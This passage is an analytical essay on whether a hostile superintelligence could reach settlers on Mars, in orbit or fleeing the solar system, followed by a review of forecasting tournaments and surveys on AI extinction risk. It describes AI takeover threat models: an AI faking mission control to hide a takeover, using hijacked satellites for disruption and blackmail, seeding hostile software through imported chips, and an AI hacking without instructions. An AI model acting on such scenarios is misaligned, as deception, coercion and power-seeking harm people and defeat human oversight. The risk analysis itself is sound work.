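News of an open attack on Earth would reach Mars in at most 22 minutes. A signal attacking the settlement could arrive at the same time, because both travel at the speed of light. Settlers who waited for proof of a takeover before cutting the link might be too late. The AI could also hide the takeover by imitating mission control, and the settlers would have few independent ways to check. People on Earth control all four spacecraft that now serve as regular relays around Mars.

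Losing contact with Earth wouldn't necessarily warn a crew on Mars of an attack. The Sun comes between the two planets about every 26 months, and McBrayer and colleagues expect every crewed Mars mission to lose contact for two to three weeks as a result. The length depends on how sensitive the link is to interference. A link that failed only within 1 degree of the Sun would be down for about three days on average, while one that failed within 10 degrees would be down for 67 days.

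An AI that took over the Earth at the start of a blackout might have weeks before anyone on Mars suspected anything, but the planets would then be badly placed for a flight. The next economical window would open about ten months later, and a ship using it would arrive about 18 months after the takeover.

Cutting the link to Earth would block new signals, but it wouldn't remove hostile software the settlers had already installed. It would also deprive the settlers of software repairs and expert advice while people on Earth could still provide them. Receiving messages on a separate computer with no connection to the air supply would be safer. The settlers would still have to trust the makers of their other computers, since a settlement that bought all its chips and programs from Earth could import the hostile AI years before the AI did anything wrong.

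### Faster ships

Better engines would remove much of the protection that distance gives against ships. McBrayer and colleagues give flight times for crewed ships, which have to slow down at Mars and later bring the crew home. A weapon wouldn't have to do either. NASA's New Horizons probe, launched towards Pluto in 2006, crossed the orbit of Mars after 78 days without visiting the planet, so existing rockets can send a small craft that far in less than three months.

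A ship travelling at 100 kilometres a second, about six times the speed at which New Horizons left the Earth, would take 6 to 46 days in a straight line. The AI would hardly need to wait for a launch window, so the longest delay in the table would fall from 34 months to about seven weeks, plus some time for steering around the Sun. These times are simple to calculate, but an engine that could reach this speed with a useful load is conjecture. Faster ships would make no difference to a settlement whose computers were already vulnerable, because a radio signal would still arrive first.

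### What an AI could do with satellites alone

A 2026 analysis by an author with a background in space science examined whether a superintelligence could use satellites to seize power on Earth. The author assumed that the superintelligence had gained some control over several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10–15 operators, but had no access to well-protected military satellites and no robots, factories or land. It could also do simple online tasks that a competent person could finish in ten minutes.

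The author distinguished three levels of power:

- **Disruption** means temporary chaos, such as grounded flights or failing phone networks. The AI could cause this easily.
- **Coercion** means lasting pressure on people to do particular things, for example through blackmail or threats of further outages. The AI could manage some of this.
- **Control** means a durable ability to dictate policy or run territory. The AI could achieve this only temporarily, and only in limited areas.

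Satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications, and many services that use satellite signals to keep time have backup clocks. Losing GPS, the American navigation system, would cost the United States about $1 billion a day according to the analysis, roughly a tenth of what COVID-19 cost it. Governments could also shut down the captured ground stations or destroy the satellites. The AI would have no way to launch new ones, and its position would weaken as people repaired their systems.

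The cost figures are engineering and economic estimates, and the forecast of who would win is conjecture. It also depends on the assumption that the AI has only satellites. An AI that also had armies or biological weapons could use satellites to watch people's movements and interfere with warnings. The author considers this supporting role more important than any attack from space alone.

The study concerns power over the Earth and doesn't discuss attacks on settlers, but its account of why satellites are vulnerable applies to settlers too. Equipment in space is hard to inspect or replace, so operators keep old hardware in use for years, and a few suppliers provide parts to many operators. But the reasons the AI fails in the study don't apply to settlers. People on Earth can live through a few weeks of disruption while engineers bring backups into service, whereas a crew might die if its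 air supply failed for that long. An AI that controlled the Earth could also keep launching replacements, which the settlers could not do.

### AI hardware in orbit

Very little AI hardware was in orbit in late 2026. In October, Google launched an experimental satellite for Suncatcher, its planned network of satellites carrying its AI chips, according to *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026). *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) describes a computer from the startup OrbitsEdge that weighs under two kilograms and draws 10 watts. The company's founder expects small jobs, such as sorting satellite images, to come first.

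The plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026 the American communications regulator authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. They would orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the last by November 2040, though Musk hopes to start launching in 2027. Six days after the approval, Nvidia announced a version of its newest AI computers for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

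Cooling may be the main obstacle, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Saxena cites an estimate that each megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of panel. At that rate, a hidden 3-megawatt copy of Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would need about 3,600 square metres, or half a football pitch. In Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker doubts that Starmind will work at all, because of "basic physical limits" on how much heat the satellites can shed.

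Today's hardware in space doesn't change how fast an AI could reach people in orbit, because signals from computers on the ground already get there in milliseconds. A completed Starmind might matter more, because it would fill the region just above the space stations with craft that an AI could steer, and would give the AI computers that could keep running for a while after the Earth's power grids failed. Some people would also like to put data centres on other planets, so that a rival country couldn't destroy them all in one strike. Settlers who hosted one would be living beside the AI's own hardware.

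### Whether people could outrun a pursuer

People who left the solar system would have more time, but a pursuer's spacecraft could be much lighter than theirs. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how easily a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. They wanted to know why humans see no sign of aliens, so pursuit was a side issue.

In one plan, robots take Mercury apart and use the material to build solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of collectors powers the mining of more material. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. This estimate suggests roughly how long an AI would take to enclose the Sun and freeze the Earth. The plan turns half of Mercury's mass into collectors, but the AI might need fewer and so could finish sooner.

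The six hours in the title are the time the collectors would need to gather enough energy to send two fusion-powered probes to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. This figure assumes a self-copying machine that weighs only 30 grams, which is conjecture. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a conservative 1980 design, gathering the energy would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan.

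Chasing one ship would take far less. A single 35-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would need about as much launch energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half, so an AI with a large industry might not have to wait for Mercury. If refugees leave at speed *v₁* and a pursuer follows *d* years later at a higher speed *v₂*, the pursuer catches them at a distance of

v₁ × v₂ × d / (v₂ − v₁).

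Speeds here are fractions of the speed of light and distances are in light years. The table gives the refugees a generous head start of 31 years:

| Refugees' speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance when caught | Years after refugees leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4 light years | 39 |
| 50% | 80% | 41 light years | 83 |
| 80% | 99% | 129 light years | 161 |
| 99% | 99% | Never caught in flight | – |

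The formula follows from physics, but the refugees would find the higher speeds hard to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a ship carrying people and a factory to weigh thousands of tonnes. To brake from half the speed of light, their fission rocket needs a launch mass of about a million times its payload, so a 3,000-tonne ship would weigh about three billion tonnes at launch. Braking from 10% of the speed of light takes a launch mass of only 12 or 13 times the payload, or under 40,000 tonnes for the same ship. The refugees would therefore probably travel more slowly than their pursuer.

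Refugees who leave early could also be overtaken by faster ships launched later. *Incessant obsolescence* is the idea that a later probe with better technology will always arrive before an earlier one. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) presents it as a postulate that must eventually stop holding. One reason, given in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), is that speeds can't keep doubling as they approach the speed of light. Refugees already travelling near that limit would be safe from pursuers with better engines, but they would need technology far beyond anything people have today.

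Dust might help the refugees by limiting how fast anyone can travel. Sandberg told MIRI that dust makes fast travel riskier inside the plane of our galaxy than between galaxies. If both sides were limited to the same speed, the pursuer would never overtake the refugees in flight, but it would still reach their new star 31 years after they did. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) concludes that when two groups compete for the same places and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins. Secrecy would therefore matter as much as speed, and a weaker group might do best to leave early and hide its destination.

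Armstrong and Sandberg describe one way refugees could escape permanently. Because the universe is expanding, a ship that leaves later can't reach quite as far, so refugees who settled just beyond their pursuer's limit would be safe for ever. At 99% of the speed of light, that limit is about 13 billion light years away. But a 31-year head start would give them a safe zone at most about 31 light years thick, and the journey there would take far longer than the present age of the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg think such an escape is more plausible for a civilisation that has already spread over several stars. A dominant power could also prevent it by sending "police probes" everywhere first.

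Within our galaxy, refugees might do better to avoid stars. If an AI sent a probe to every star, the probes would arrive before any slower ship, but a ship drifting between stars would be much harder to find. The people aboard would have to live on the supplies they brought, recycling them for as long as they wanted to stay hidden.

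## What forecasters and surveys say about extinction and its timing

Forecasters who estimate the risk of extinction from AI usually give the probability that it will happen by a certain date, most often 2100. These forecasts help show how much of the disagreement is about timing, but they can't establish how fast an attack would be.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in July 2023, reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that helped others do so.

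The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 follow-up, give the median forecasts for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
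| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. But it suggests that both groups expected at least three in four AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 people alive. Participants often raised the difficulty of killing nearly everyone, which helps explain why both groups thought extinction less likely than catastrophe. It explains much less of the gap between the groups, because the experts' figure was already nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, compared with about eight times for extinction.

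### How the forecasts have fared

Participants last changed these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI models, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

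A superforecaster who gave a low risk of extinction because they expected AI to advance slowly now has a reason to raise it, but a mathematics contest is little evidence against the view that people are too scattered to all be killed. By contrast, participants overestimated progress in some physical technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Two or three technologies are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the view that software can advance quickly while machinery lags behind.

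The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that their 3% estimate is more accurate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risks. The next large set of answers will come in 2030.

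### Two months of argument

Some readers of the tournament report suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. To find out, the institute brought 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people together in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

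The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and meeting in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count.

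The debate changed few minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so these medians don't represent the opinion of experts as a whole. They also aren't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes that a takeover has already happened.

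The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics thought mass death about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, so their low estimate for catastrophe may partly reflect doubts that AI would kill the last survivors. But the concerned group's estimate for mass death was still 32 times the sceptics' estimate.

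One sceptic gave the example of Iqaluit, a town of under 10,000 people in northern Canada, reachable only by air or sea. A concerned participant, under the alias Pascal, expected an AI to deal with such places before it attacked. In Pascal's scenario, AI first raises economic growth to 15% a year. It then takes one to ten years to push growth above 100%, and another one to ten to become able to destroy humanity. Meanwhile it wins enough public support to reshape the world so that few people live out of reach, and it learns where those few are. Even if the killing were quick, the preparation would take two to twenty years.

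### Speed or eventual outcome

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about the next thousand years. They combined several bad outcomes of AI: extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
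| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The gap between the groups is about 27 percentage points before 2100 but only 10 over the whole period. On this measure, more than three-fifths of their disagreement about the period before 2100 is about when something terrible will happen rather than whether it will.

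That doesn't mean they agree about eventual extinction, because the combined outcomes include some that nearly everyone could survive. The groups were much further apart on extinction alone. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately kill everyone by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptical group's was 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended result of an AI's actions, the medians were 3% and 0.01%.

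The sceptics and the concerned group both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom (out of 11) answered "never". The sceptics thought some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

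A sceptic with the alias James would have worried much more about the 22nd to 24th centuries. James expected superintelligence to arrive late and to take time to become misaligned, and added that "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans". Only the last of these delays is about how fast the killing would happen. Someone could accept the sceptics' date of 2450 and still expect the killing to take only a day.

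### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. For each question, they gave the chance of a yes and their risk estimates after a yes and after a no. A good question had to be both informative and uncertain, because even a shocking event changes estimates little on average if it is very unlikely.

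The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could plan how to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average. Most of that reduction would come from a "no", which would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" only 1% likely.

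The most informative question for each group was about people it already trusted. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. The sceptics' second choice, which was more relevant to the speed of an attack, was whether a panel of superforecasters would become more than 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction would exist by 2100.

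Another of the sceptics' leading questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million because the AI had sought power, for example by hacking without instructions. Nine of the 11 sceptics said a yes would make them more worried. OpenAI has since arguably done this, when it decided to shut away the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

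The participants sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean. If AI pushed world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think an existential catastrophe more likely, because they would see the growth as proof of how powerful AI had become. Eight would think a catastrophe less likely, because they would see the growth as proof that people could control AI.

### Arguments in public

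Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how people argue about AI risk in public. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised version covers nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models did most of the analysis:

1. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on AI risk and divided them into chains of reasoning that led from premises to a conclusion. A third model combined their work.
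2. The researchers paired each optimistic chain about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs.
3. The models found the points where each pair conflicted and identified the "roots", the disagreements from which the others followed.

In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. Neither thinks extinction is acceptable. Across all the pairs, 40% of the roots of disagreement were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were value judgements.

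The researchers also counted how many speakers used each argument:

| Argument | Speakers |
|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity | 12 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| Physical and infrastructure limits would prevent a fast takeover | 2 |
| AI would still depend on people, and exterminating them would be extremely hard | 1 |
| The Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 |

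Only two speakers argued that physical limits would prevent a fast takeover. They said that the necessary computers take years to build and that AI couldn't spread quickly around the world, which would give people time to respond. The optimists more often denied that superintelligence was coming soon, so they had less need to discuss how quickly it could kill.

The counts don't show that the argument from physical limits is weak, or even unpopular. Fridman chose the guests and most of the questions, and a guest who never mentioned factories may still think they matter. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries, so they wouldn't have noticed an argument missing from a summary.

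### What a probability can show without a precedent

The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Chance may account for some of the difference, because different people answered each version, but the figures are too unstable for fine comparisons. The survey also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how many deaths the respondents expected.

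Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters in this field wait a long time to learn whether they were right and have few good short-term substitutes for those outcomes. Even waiting until 2100 might not help much. If no existential catastrophe has happened by then, the sceptics will have given that outcome a 99.9% probability and the concerned group 80%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should favour the sceptics by only 56% to 44%.

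Forecasters have no earlier case to count, so they have to choose a comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that people who predict a break with history must rely on longer theoretical arguments because they have no precedent to cite. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is flawed. That is a fair reason for caution, but those records come mostly from political questions that cover two years or less.

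None of these forecasts separately estimates the chance that people off Earth would survive. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the ten people in orbit in December 2026 would be too few to prevent it. A self-sufficient Mars town of 10,000 might be enough if the judges counted it, but under the 2024 study's definition it would still be an existential catastrophe if the town were all that remained and never grew to a million people.
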